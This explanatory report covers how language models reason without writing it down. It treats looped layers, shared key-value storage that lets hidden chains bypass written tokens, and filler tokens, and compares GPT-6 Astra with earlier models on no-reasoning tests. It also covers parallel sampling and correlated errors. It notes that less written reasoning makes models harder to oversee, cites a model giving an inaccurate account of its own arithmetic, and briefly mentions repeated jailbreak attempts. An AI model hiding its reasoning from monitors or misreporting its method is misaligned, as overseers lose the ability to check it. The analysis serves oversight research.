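The full-bandwidth transformer, which Raschka also describes, still writes a token at every step, but a trained gate combines that token's vector with the final vector from the previous pass and feeds the result into the next pass. In tests with a model of a billion weights, this shortened the written reasoning on a set of math problems without reducing accuracy. The shortening disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions, and they didn't test whether adding ordinary layers would have had the same effect.

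Feeding the final vector from each pass into the next increases serial depth far more than a fixed number of loops does. A 60-layer model that does this while writing 1,000 tokens has an unbroken chain of 60,000 layers. The text doesn't interrupt the chain, so readers may learn little about the computation from it. Sheffield and colleagues find scaled-up versions of this design especially concerning because the hidden chain can continue through the whole context window.

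Training such models is slow. An ordinary transformer can process all the tokens of a training text in parallel, but if each input depends on the previous final vector, the model has to process them one at a time. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025), which studies a different kind of recurrent model, describes this sequential processing as close to the worst case for current hardware. It still considers recurrent models worth exploring, because some abilities may require computation that can't run in parallel. Written reasoning largely avoids the problem, because once the model has finished writing a text, it can train on all the tokens in parallel.

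### When loops share their stored keys and values

A looped model can have a long hidden chain even if it loops only a few times per token. Whether it does depends on how it stores keys and values.

If a 60-layer model loops through its layers four times for each token and keeps separate keys and values for each loop, the first loop of a new token reads only what the first loops of earlier tokens stored. Every hidden chain of computation therefore moves up through the loops and ends after at most 240 layers, unless it passes through a written token.

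If the designers save memory by keeping only two sets of keys and values, the third loop overwrites what the first loop stored, and the fourth overwrites what the second stored. The next token's first loop then reads the keys and values from the previous token's third loop, so it starts with results that are already two loops deep. By its own third loop it has added another two, which it passes on to the token after that. Each token lengthens the hidden chain by 120 layers, so the chain's length has no fixed limit.

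| Design with 60 layers | Longest chain over 1,000 written tokens | Longest part that bypasses the written tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 60,000 layers | 60 layers |
| Four loops, separate keys and values | 240,000 | 240 |
| Four loops, two shared sets | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | 60,000 | 60,000 |

The 2025 research model offers a storage scheme of this kind. The developers of Nanbeige4.2-3B also tried sharing keys and values between its two loops, but the model performed worse, so they released the version with a separate set for each loop.

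This argument shows only that a path exists, and a model may not use it. In training, all the tokens of a text usually go through each loop together, so a token's first loop can't use the results of the previous token's later loops. The path is available only when the model processes tokens one at a time, as it does when it writes. A model may therefore get little practice using the path unless its developers also train it one token at a time. Still, calculating opaque serial depth requires knowing which loops can read which stored keys and values, as well as the number of loops per token.

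### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, 2026, two days before OpenAI began releasing Astra, the news site The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth. Other articles soon presented this as fact, including Kahn's in Fortune and TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning*. OpenAI hasn't published the architecture. Raschka thinks Astra very probably uses some looping, but he treats this as unconfirmed and attributes most of the model's abilities to better training and data.

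Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was responding to The Information's story when he said that the depth of Astra's computation graph is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Several designs would fit that description. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, for example, Astra could have 200 ordinary layers, 100 layers that run twice, or 50 that run four times. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping so that the model's reasoning would stay legible. That would confirm that Astra has some looping, but Kahn paraphrases the remark, and Pachocki's published statement doesn't mention looping.

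Pachocki also didn't specify whether he meant depth for one token or for a whole text. The online post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* takes him to mean that Astra's hidden serial depth is not much greater than GPT-4's. This is the natural reading, and it is correct if each loop keeps its own keys and values. But if he meant depth for one token and the loops share keys and values, the hidden serial depth across a whole text could be much greater. There is no public evidence that Astra's loops, if it has any, share them.

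Astra writes fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol at the same accuracy. This could be a sign of looping, since Raschka notes that a model with more passes per token may need less written reasoning. But a more capable model also makes fewer mistakes that it has to correct in writing. For example, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80 percent more tokens than Sol for similar performance, and a difference in size is enough to explain that. Whatever the cause, a model is harder for people to oversee when it writes down less of its reasoning.

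In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published three days after Astra's release, Pachocki (2026) connects models' growing ability to work without written reasoning to better pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. He doesn't mention looping there either.

Later reports point more towards a change in architecture, but they are secondhand. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, from October 2026, states that OpenAI changed its architecture so that models can think for longer before writing each token. The Russian business publication Инк describes an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. According to Инк, the study lists architectural decisions, training methods and efforts to cut computing costs among the reasons models' reasoning has become less visible. Neither report establishes how many loops Astra uses or what those loops share. Pachocki's statement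 about depth came before GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor that thezvi reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, so we can't assume it covers that model.

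## What models can work out without writing anything down

A language model can do some multi-step reasoning in a single forward pass, though often not by the method a person would use. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced a few of these methods in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million features, units that each tend to respond to something recognizable, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. They used the copy to suggest which features activate which others, then tested this by suppressing or swapping features in the real model and checking whether its answer changed as expected.

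### Adding 36 and 59

The model adds 36 and 59 along two paths at the same time. One path estimates the size of the sum, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other works out only the last digit, which is 5 because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Later features combine the two results to get 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. The estimate can be off by up to four in either direction without changing the answer.

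At school, people learn to add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add the tens. They need the carry before they can finish the tens, so adding two ten-digit numbers can take ten steps in a row. The model's two paths run in parallel, which suits a computation that can do many operations at once but few in sequence. Both methods rely on a memorized table of one-digit sums.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school, including carrying the 1. They explain that a model learns to give explanations by imitating the ones in its training text, but learns to add through a separate process that gives it no insight into its own method. A model's account of its unwritten reasoning is therefore poor evidence of how it reached its answer.

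The model also uses the last-digit features outside explicit sums. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it has to predict the year of publication, which is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. The features for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" are active there, and when the researchers replaced them with those for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model predicted 1998.

### Using one fact to find another

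Claude 3.5 Haiku can name the capital of the state that contains Dallas in one pass, by getting from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced its Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". They also found that the model uses a direct route from Dallas to Austin at the same time. The example shows that two-step recall happens, but not how often, since their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

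Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for intermediate results in a different way. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated the direction of change in a layer's vectors that, averaged over 1,000 texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word, either immediately or later. They could then identify which words' directions were present in the vectors, including those of words the model never writes. In the middle layers, about 25 of these directions are typically active at once, and together they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the vectors.

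This small part of the model matters a lot for reasoning. The model answers "8" when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. If the researchers swap the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", it answers "6". On 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

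In another example, Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in series. The number 21 reached the top of the list about 71 percent of the way through the layers, 42 got there eight percent later, and 49 only in the last few layers. Each step needs the result of the one before, unlike the two paths for 36 + 59.

Other abilities don't depend on the word directions. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the model's internal direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. When the researchers removed the ten most active word directions at every position across a wide band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test hardly changed.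 Accuracy on math word problems fell much less if the model could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

The word directions carry meaningful content only from about 38 to 92 percent of the way through the layers, so an unwritten chain of reasoning that depends on them can use only about half of the model's depth. However, the method may miss content in earlier layers, and it has trouble with ideas that take more than one token to express.

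### Measuring unwritten reasoning in human minutes

In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, measured how hard a math problem models can solve when they have to answer immediately. He estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 gets half of competition problems right when they take a human 3.5 minutes, and that this time horizon had been doubling about every nine months.

Greenblatt used Opus 4.5, with written reasoning allowed, to estimate how long a typical contestant would take, rather than timing people. If all its estimates were twice as long as the real times, the horizon would be 1.75 minutes, but the doubling time would stay the same. The trend is therefore somewhat more reliable than the number of minutes.

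### Why a row of dots can help

Greenblatt also found that Opus 4.5 solved 51 percent of these problems, up from 45 percent, when the prompt included filler before the answer. Filler is meaningless extra text, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300.

Earlier models did not benefit from filler text. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested whether the extra computation alone explained why writing helps by replacing a model's written reasoning with dots, up to the length of the longest reasoning text collected for each question. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler on common question-answering and math tests, though small models could learn to use dots after special training.

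Filler tokens let a model do more computation in parallel without adding serial depth. If a 60-layer model gets 100 dots after a question, each dot has its own vector, which passes through all 60 layers and can collect information from the question. But the model doesn't feed a dot's result back into layer 1, so the longest chain of steps it can take without writing anything down is still 60 layers long. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* accordingly points out that filler can't get a transformer beyond TC⁰.

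Suppose a model is asked for the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6). Without filler, it has to look up both numbers and add them in the few positions between the end of the question and the answer. With filler, it can look up 74 at one dot and 6 at another, so it only has to add them at the answer's position.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found this pattern in DeepSeek V3, a large open model. With ten dots, the first number was easiest to read from the vectors of the first few dots and the second number from later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers were usually present but the sum was missing, so the model had failed at the addition step after retrieving the facts.

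The table gives the percentage of correct answers without filler and with it, for DeepSeek V3 and another open model, Kimi K2.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add two recalled numbers | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| Look up a name and give one of its letters | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| Solve a short chain of equations | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

The gain on equations was large even though they have to be solved in order. Brauer and colleagues found that with filler, the intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers as without it, but spread over more positions. The dots therefore did not act like written steps, and probably gave the model more room for each part of a chain that already fit within its layers.

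Brauer and colleagues tested whether the model used what was stored at the dots by copying the keys and values there from one question into another. In one test, the questions asked for different facts plus the same number, for example the age at which Mozart died plus 93. With 100 dots, the model gave the answer to the question the keys and values came from 13 percent of the time. This is far from a complete switch, but it means the dots held information about the particular question. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as one would expect, since those positions have no access to the question.

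Extra computation isn't the whole explanation, though. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models and found gains of up to 13 percentage points, depending on the model, the task and the kind of filler. On multiplication, the kinds of filler that hurt Qwen3-235B, an open model, most when the prompt had no worked examples helped it most when the prompt had several. On multiplication without examples, filler helped even when the researchers blocked attention from the filler to all earlier text, so the model can't have been working on the problem at the filler positions. The filler may instead have changed how the model spread its attention over the text, or put the model into a more suitable mode of answering.

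### Tests of GPT-6 Astra

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra without written reasoning on 37 sets of tasks from an earlier study, which found a time horizon of 3.0 minutes for GPT-5.5. Accuracy on competition math rose from 39 percent for GPT-5.5 to 77 percent for Astra, and accuracy on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 rose from 1 percent to 55 percent. Adding 500 filler numbers raised Astra's math accuracy by another 12 points, but filler lowered its score on a different task by as much as 14 points.

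Turning these scores into a horizon proved difficult. The method assumes that the chance of success falls smoothly as problems get longer, following the curve

p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵃ),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and a sets how steeply success falls. For the 31 sets with short answers, the best fit had h = 150 minutes and a = 0.276. With these values, Astra would solve 80 percent of one-minute problems and 50 percent of problems that take two and a half hours, but also 27 percent of those that take a person 96 hours. The curve is so flat because Astra scored at least 98 percent on ten of the sets, and few of the rest contained long problems.

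To get a more believable figure, the researchers added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. The estimated horizon fell to about 19 minutes, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour, and they consider 15 to 40 minutes most likely. They note in their summary that this agrees with the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 30 minutes for math alone. In an earlier study, they had predicted that horizons would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

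A reader objected that the upper end of the range depends on the invented zeros, and that Astra might well get about half of real two- to four-hour tasks right. The objection seems correct, since replacing the ten imaginary sets of increasingly long tasks with one set of two-hour tasks raises the upper end from about an hour to 219 hours. The evidence for a big improvement on many tasks is strong, but the estimate in minutes is close to a guess.

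A separate test used chains of facts instead of human times. In September 2026, one tester wrote 24 new questions and put each to Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol at least 20 times, collecting 540 answers per model. One question was roughly this: take the inventor Belgrade's international airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time and Sol 30 percent of the time. The tester then made the question longer by describing Belgrade instead of naming it.

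| How the question identifies Belgrade | Astra | Sol | Answers per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| As the last national capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| As the last capital down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| As the last capital down the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Astra can almost certainly recall where Einstein was born, yet its accuracy fell from 62 percent to 20 percent when it needed this one extra fact. The 20 percent figure is imprecise because it represents only four correct answers out of 20, but the general pattern is what we would expect if each lookup used part of a limited depth. Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 questions.

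A model knows some facts better than others, so random arithmetic is a cleaner way to measure how long a chain it can follow. Another test gave models starting values for four variables and a list of instructions, such as subtracting d from b or setting d to a plus 1. The model had to give the final value of one variable without writing anything else. Astra's accuracy fell to half on lists about four times as long as those for Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and about seven times as long as those for GPT-4.

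These comparisons assume that Astra wasn't reasoning in hidden text. OpenAI's software reported zero reasoning tokens for every answer in both tests and for all 71,000 answers in the horizon study. Outsiders can't check that count, but Astra's failures on the harder questions also suggest that it wrote no hidden reasoning.

### Why Astra does better

Memorized answers can explain only a little of the improvement. Greenblatt's competition problems were old enough to be in the training data, but the airport questions were new and the arithmetic was random. Astra may still have trained on similar exercises, which would have taught it a skill rather than particular answers.

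Shortcuts explain part of the arithmetic result. If a list ends by dividing a small number by a larger one and rounding down, the result is 0 whatever the earlier instructions did, so a model can often guess it without following the whole list. The tester noticed that Astra could predict the results of some long, simple lists this way, and made two new versions of the test using operations that don't favor particular results. One version used only swaps, and the other used addition, subtraction and exclusive or, an operation on binary digits. All the models did worse on the new versions, but Astra could still handle lists about three times as long as any other model tested could.

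Looping through the same layers would especially help with chains of facts. A second loop sends an intermediate result through the early layers again, so the model can use it to look up a fact stored only in those layers. This could make a big difference even if Astra's total depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, as OpenAI's chief scientist says. But OpenAI hasn't confirmed that Astra has loops, and the tests can't detect them. If Astra's hidden chain could also continue from token to token through shared keys and values, as some looped designs allow, it would be very well suited to following long lists of instructions. Astra does fail on longer lists, though this could be because it runs out of depth or because small errors add up.

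Astra could also be making better use of an ordinary stack of layers. Brauer and colleagues examined wrong answers and found that a model can have every fact it needs and still fail to combine them, so a model can improve without added depth. A model that learned to combine swaps in pairs, as in the cup example, would also follow much longer lists with the same layers. OpenAI's explanation, better pretraining, is compatible with this but doesn't specify what Astra learned to do differently.

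The current evidence doesn't show whether Astra uses loops or makes better use of the same depth, and Astra may well do both. The arithmetic results show that total depth is a poor guide to how long a chain a model can follow. If Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, the sevenfold difference between them can't come from depth alone, unless OpenAI's figure leaves out some hidden chain between tokens.

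A horizon of 30 minutes also doesn't mean that Astra can think like a person for 30 minutes. The tester who wrote the airport questions estimated that people who know the facts could answer them in under two minutes, yet Astra usually missed the longest one. In the horizon study, Astra's horizon ranged from 15 seconds on KenKen, a number puzzle similar to Sudoku, to 2.6 hours on spotting sabotage in an AI agent's actions. Spotting sabotage may take a person hours because there is a lot to read, which a transformer can do in parallel. In KenKen, each number limits the others, and a person who gets stuck can try a number, see that it fails and go back.

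## Many attempts at the same problem

A model can give a thousand different answers to the same question because the program that runs it picks each token partly at random. Suppose a model begins a geometry solution with "Let" 60 percent of the time and with "Draw" 40 percent. After "Let" it usually sets up equations, and after "Draw" it usually looks for similar triangles, so one early pick can change the whole solution. At a temperature of zero, the program would always pick the most likely token, and the thousand attempts would be almost identical.

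Parallel sampling means running a model many times on one problem and then choosing among the results or combining them. With enough chips, all the attempts can run at once, so a thousand of them take no longer than the slowest one. More attempts don't make the chain of reasoning any longer, though, because no attempt can build on another.

### The chance of at least one success

If each attempt has a probability p of being right, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

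1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and a 95 percent chance in 300. If the success rate per attempt, p, is small, reaching a 95 percent chance takes about 3/p attempts, though more attempts don't help if p is zero.

Coverage is the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how coverage grows as the number of attempts per problem rises to 10,000. The models it tested are long out of date, but the study established the pattern that researchers have since tried to explain.

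| Model | Task | Coverage, one attempt | Coverage, many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Lite) | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Gemma-2B | Competition programming (CodeContests) | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M | Competition math (MATH) | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |

The best system of the time fixed 43 percent of the SWE-bench Lite bugs in a single attempt, but a weaker model fixed more with 250 attempts per bug. Repetition could also be cheaper. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 for the whole test and solved 30 percent of the bugs, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and solved 27 percent. But none of the Pythia models solved any CodeContests problem, even in 10,000 attempts. A later section discusses how far repeated attempts can make up for missing ability.

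The formula holds for one problem at a time, and it overestimates coverage when applied to a model's average success rate across problems. Suppose a model solves half the problems in a test 20 percent of the time and the other half never. Its average success rate is 10 percent, so the formula predicts 99.5 percent coverage after 50 attempts, but the actual coverage is 50 percent. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the error is always an overestimate when problems differ in difficulty.

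Differences in difficulty also explain the shape of the curves that Brown and colleagues found. For a single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, by the same factor with each new attempt. Averaged over a whole test, progress is much slower and roughly follows a power law,

−log(average success rate) ≈ a·k⁻ᵇ,

where a and b depend on the model and the test. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed that both facts can be true together if a few problems have extremely low success rates.

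If a test's problems have success rates spaced evenly between 0 and 1, the average share still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), so 9 attempts leave 10 percent, 99 leave 1 percent, and 999 leave 0.1 percent. The easy problems are solved almost immediately, and nearly all later failures come from problems with success rates close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that an average curve follows a power law only if the test has enough of these very hard problems, and that their distribution determines b.

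The same pattern appears when people repeatedly try to get a model to comply with harmful requests. One small Llama model was an exception that supports the explanation. It complied with every request within the permitted number of attempts, so none were very hard, and its curve rose faster than any power law.

### Finding a right answer and recognizing it

A person who asks for one answer gains nothing from a right answer hidden among 999 wrong ones. Something has to pick it out.

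A perfect checker makes it easy to pick out a correct attempt. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. A system can generate proofs until Lean accepts one, and its success rate then equals its coverage. Software tests are less reliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 percent of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results for the same solution. For 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, the tests rejected some solutions known to be correct.

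Where no such program exists, the system can use a learned judge, a model trained to estimate how good an answer is, and return the answer with the highest score. A judge's rare mistakes matter most on hard problems. Suppose a model is right 1 percent of the time, and its judge passes every right answer but also 1 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, the judge passes 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones, so only about half of the answers that pass are right. Making ten times as many attempts would not change this proportion. If the model were right 30 percent of the time, 98 percent of the answers that passed would be right.

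Majority voting doesn't need a judge, since the system returns whichever answer comes up most often. It works well if the right answer is the most common one, even if it comes up less than half the time. But suppose a model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time, perhaps because it doesn't convert minutes into hours. The other 30 percent of its answers are all different. The table compares voting, with ties broken at random, to a perfect checker.

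| Attempts | Perfect checker finds a right answer | Vote picks the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 35% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 11% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.01% |

When a model's most common answer to a problem is wrong, voting among a few attempts helps slightly at first because it weeds out the scattered answers, but with more attempts the common mistake wins almost every time. Bay and Yearick point out that voting can't raise accuracy above the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is right. They say the vote usually settles within a few dozen attempts.

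Brown and colleagues found that a model can produce right answers to many more problems than voting or a learned judge can pick them out for. With 100 attempts per problem, a small Llama 3 model got at least one right answer on 82.9 percent of MATH problems, and with 10,000 attempts it did so on 98.44 percent. Over the same range, the selection method that improved most went only from 40.50 to 41.41 percent. A better judge might have done more. The researchers read 105 solutions with right answers to grade-school problems, and over 90 percent of them used valid reasoning, even on problems the model rarely solved. So most of the right answers weren't lucky guesses, and a judge could look for the valid reasoning behind them.

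### Correlated errors

A thousand attempts by one model tell us much less than a thousand independent opinions would. If each attempt has a probability s of being right, the share of right answers among n independent attempts has a variance of s(1 − s)/n. When the attempts have a correlation of ρ with one another, this variance is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times as large. The n attempts are therefore worth

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

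independent ones, and this number never exceeds 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.2, a thousand attempts are worth about five.

The correlation can be high even though the program makes every random pick separately. If a model always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the others, one attempt at a problem predicts all the rest, and ρ is 1. ρ is 0 if the model solves every problem half the time, because one attempt then doesn't help predict the next. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, measured a correlation of about 0.59 for a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on grade-school math problems. Its 32 attempts per problem were equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. A single attempt was right 79.2 percent of the time and the majority of 32 was right 81.9 percent, whereas a calculation that assumed independence predicted 100 percent.

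Asking the question in different ways helps a little. Yu and colleagues gave each of eight attempts its own instructions, such as to use algebra or to start from an estimate. The correlation fell in 55 of 60 combinations of model and test, and the average drop across all 60 was 16 percent. But the changes in accuracy were small, and some were negative.

The figure of five for a thousand attempts describes how precisely they measure a success rate, but it doesn't determine how much a vote gains from them. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) gives a counterexample in which voters all copy one common answer some of the time and otherwise decide independently. To add our own numbers, suppose there are a thousand voters, each right 60 percent of the time, and they copy 20 percent of the time, which makes ρ equal to 0.2. When they decide independently, the majority is almost certain to be right, so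 the vote is right 92 percent of the time overall. A vote among five independent voters would be right only 68 percent of the time. The formula is even less informative about coverage, because a thousand attempts can turn up a rare answer that five would almost certainly miss.

Using different models helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. They counted how often two models that were both wrong on a question had chosen the same wrong answer.

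| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 60% | 33% |

Some of this agreement would occur among people too, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often than inaccurate ones, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers and similar designs. An operator who picks the best models from several companies may therefore get less variety than expected. Shared mistakes also affect grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, any mistake a model shared with the grader counted as correct, so the method overrated models less accurate than the grader.

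*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The panel's majority was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best single member 71.8 percent. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 percent. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, which should have happened less than once if their errors had been independent. By the formula above, the nine votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. People also disagreed on many of the items, so a panel might do better on questions with clearer answers. But Kohli found a similar figure, 2.0, when the models had to choose the better of two answers.

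Sameness is harder to measure in open-ended writing, where we can't count how often responses share a wrong answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 requests of the kind people send to chatbots. The study turned each response into a vector and measured how closely pairs of vectors pointed in the same direction, with 1 meaning identical. In 79 percent of cases, a model's 50 responses to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

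These similarities are less striking than they look. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that the original study compared them only with the similarity between responses to unrelated requests, which is around 0.11. Because any two sensible responses to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, the critics looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They found that 20 to 32 percent of these pairs also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains.

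It is also unclear whether people's answers would be more varied. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the responses mentioned a river, but writers have compared time to a river since antiquity. A comparison with human responses would settle this, but those are hard to collect now that paid volunteers may use a chatbot to write them. Rewording the request, for example by telling the model to avoid clichés, made the most common idea less dominant but did not clearly increase the number of different ideas.

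### One long chain or many short ones

An operator with a budget of 16,000 tokens can use them on one long chain of reasoning or on eight parallel chains of 2,000 tokens each. The single chain takes about eight times as long and uses somewhat more compute, because attention takes more compute per token as the chain grows. Experiments on which is more accurate have given conflicting results.

Several papers favor short chains. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) spent a 16,000-token budget either on parallel chains or on a single chain, which the program extended by adding "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop. The parallel chains were about 22 percent more accurate. According to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), models that revise their own answers tend to return to the same ones, and earlier work hasn't shown that revision by unmodified models gives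 better answers than fresh attempts. *Don't Overthink it* (2025) found that the shortest chain for a question was up to 34.5 percentage points more accurate than the longest. This doesn't prove that length causes errors, since a model that makes an early mistake may write more while trying to recover.

Other experiments favor long chains. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models had to carry out a long series of steps correctly. Letting a Gemma 3 model reason in writing helped a lot, while spending the same number of tokens on a vote among direct answers helped only slightly. For image generation, *UniT* (2026) reports that four images made in sequence, each improving on the last, matched the best of ten made independently. Making images in parallel was still faster.

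*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) explains when one long chain must beat many short ones. A model gets a jumbled list of connections between points and has to say which of two destinations a starting point leads to. Suppose the points form two separate paths of 100 connections each, and each reasoning step reveals only the neighbors of one point. A chain of 99 steps can follow a path from one end to the other and always answer correctly. A chain of 49 steps can't link the start to either destination, so it is right exactly half the time. A vote among a million such chains does no better, because none of them has any evidence about the answer. If two chains could share their findings, they could start from opposite ends and meet in the middle, but this requires communication, which the next section covers.

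Even when a short chain can succeed, it may do so only rarely. Consider a route with ten forks, where one branch reaches the next fork in 10 steps and the other in 20. A chain of 200 steps always reaches the end. A chain of 100 steps reaches it only if it happens to take the short branch at all ten forks, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance. For a 95 percent chance that at least one short chain reaches the end, an operator would need about 3,000 of them, or 300,000 steps in total. Each additional fork doubles the number of short chains needed but adds only 20 steps to the long one. Mirtaheri and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in experiments with small models they trained and with a 32-billion-weight reasoning model.

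Whether a short chain can finish the problem explains most of the conflict between the experiments. If it can't, as in the path example, extra tokens should go into a longer chain. Once a chain can reach an answer, forcing it to continue often adds little, and the tokens are better used on fresh attempts that might avoid its mistake. Fresh attempts help most when a problem has several possible approaches and some way to check the result.

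AI labs sell parallel reasoning as a premium product. In 2025, Google introduced a Gemini mode called Deep Think and xAI released Grok 4 Heavy. Both explore several lines of reasoning at once and return a single answer, and both were at first available only on expensive subscriptions. Because the customer receives only one answer, coverage helps only if the system chooses or combines the results well.

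### Trying every approach

Someone with ten ideas for a proof, each of which would take a month to work out, has to choose carefully where to start. Suppose the best idea has a 40 percent chance of working and the other nine have 10 percent each. Even a person who picks the best one first has only a 40 percent chance of succeeding in the first month. Ten copies of a model can pursue all ten ideas at once, and if the ideas' chances are independent, there is a 77 percent chance that at least one works. Nobody has to work out in advance which idea is best, and a proof checker can discard the failures in seconds.

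A mind that can make many attempts at a problem has less need for good judgment about where to begin, which takes human experts years to acquire. It still needs a list of ideas that includes one that works, and a quick way to check them. If a person had to spend a day checking each of a thousand proposed proofs, the work would take almost three years, and choosing a few promising ideas at the start would be valuable again. Failed attempts also have to be harmless, as they are when a model writes a thousand versions of a program and deletes 999 of them. Surgery doesn't meet this condition, because a failed operation can injure the patient.

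## One task divided among many threads

Two reasoning chains that exchange their findings can solve a problem that neither could solve alone. In the path example from the previous section, a chain of 49 steps could only guess which of two destinations the starting point led to, because each path had 100 connections. But one chain could follow the path for 50 steps from the start while another works back 50 steps from the first destination. If they reach the same point, the start leads to that destination. Otherwise, it leads to the other. This takes about half the time a single chain would need, for about the same total work, but the two results must be compared to determine which destination is right.

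A thread is one of several lines of thought that run at the same time on parts of one task. Threads usually work in a cycle. A coordinator, often a language model itself, splits the task and writes instructions for each part, and the threads work on their parts in parallel. The coordinator then merges the results and starts another round if something is missing. One round takes

time to split + time of the slowest thread + time to merge.

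Suppose a model has to write a report on five companies. Planning takes two minutes, each company takes ten, and combining the findings takes five. A single thread needs 57 minutes, and five threads with one company each need 17. If one company takes 25 minutes because its records are hard to find, the five threads need 32 minutes, and four of them sit idle for 15.

### Where the cycle breaks

Splitting a task among threads doesn't help when each step needs the result of the one before. If one thread is looking for the witness to an accident, another can't prepare questions for that witness yet. It can guess who the witness will be, but a wrong guess makes its work useless. When only part of a task can be divided, the part that can't be divided limits the total speedup, as Amdahl's law describes.

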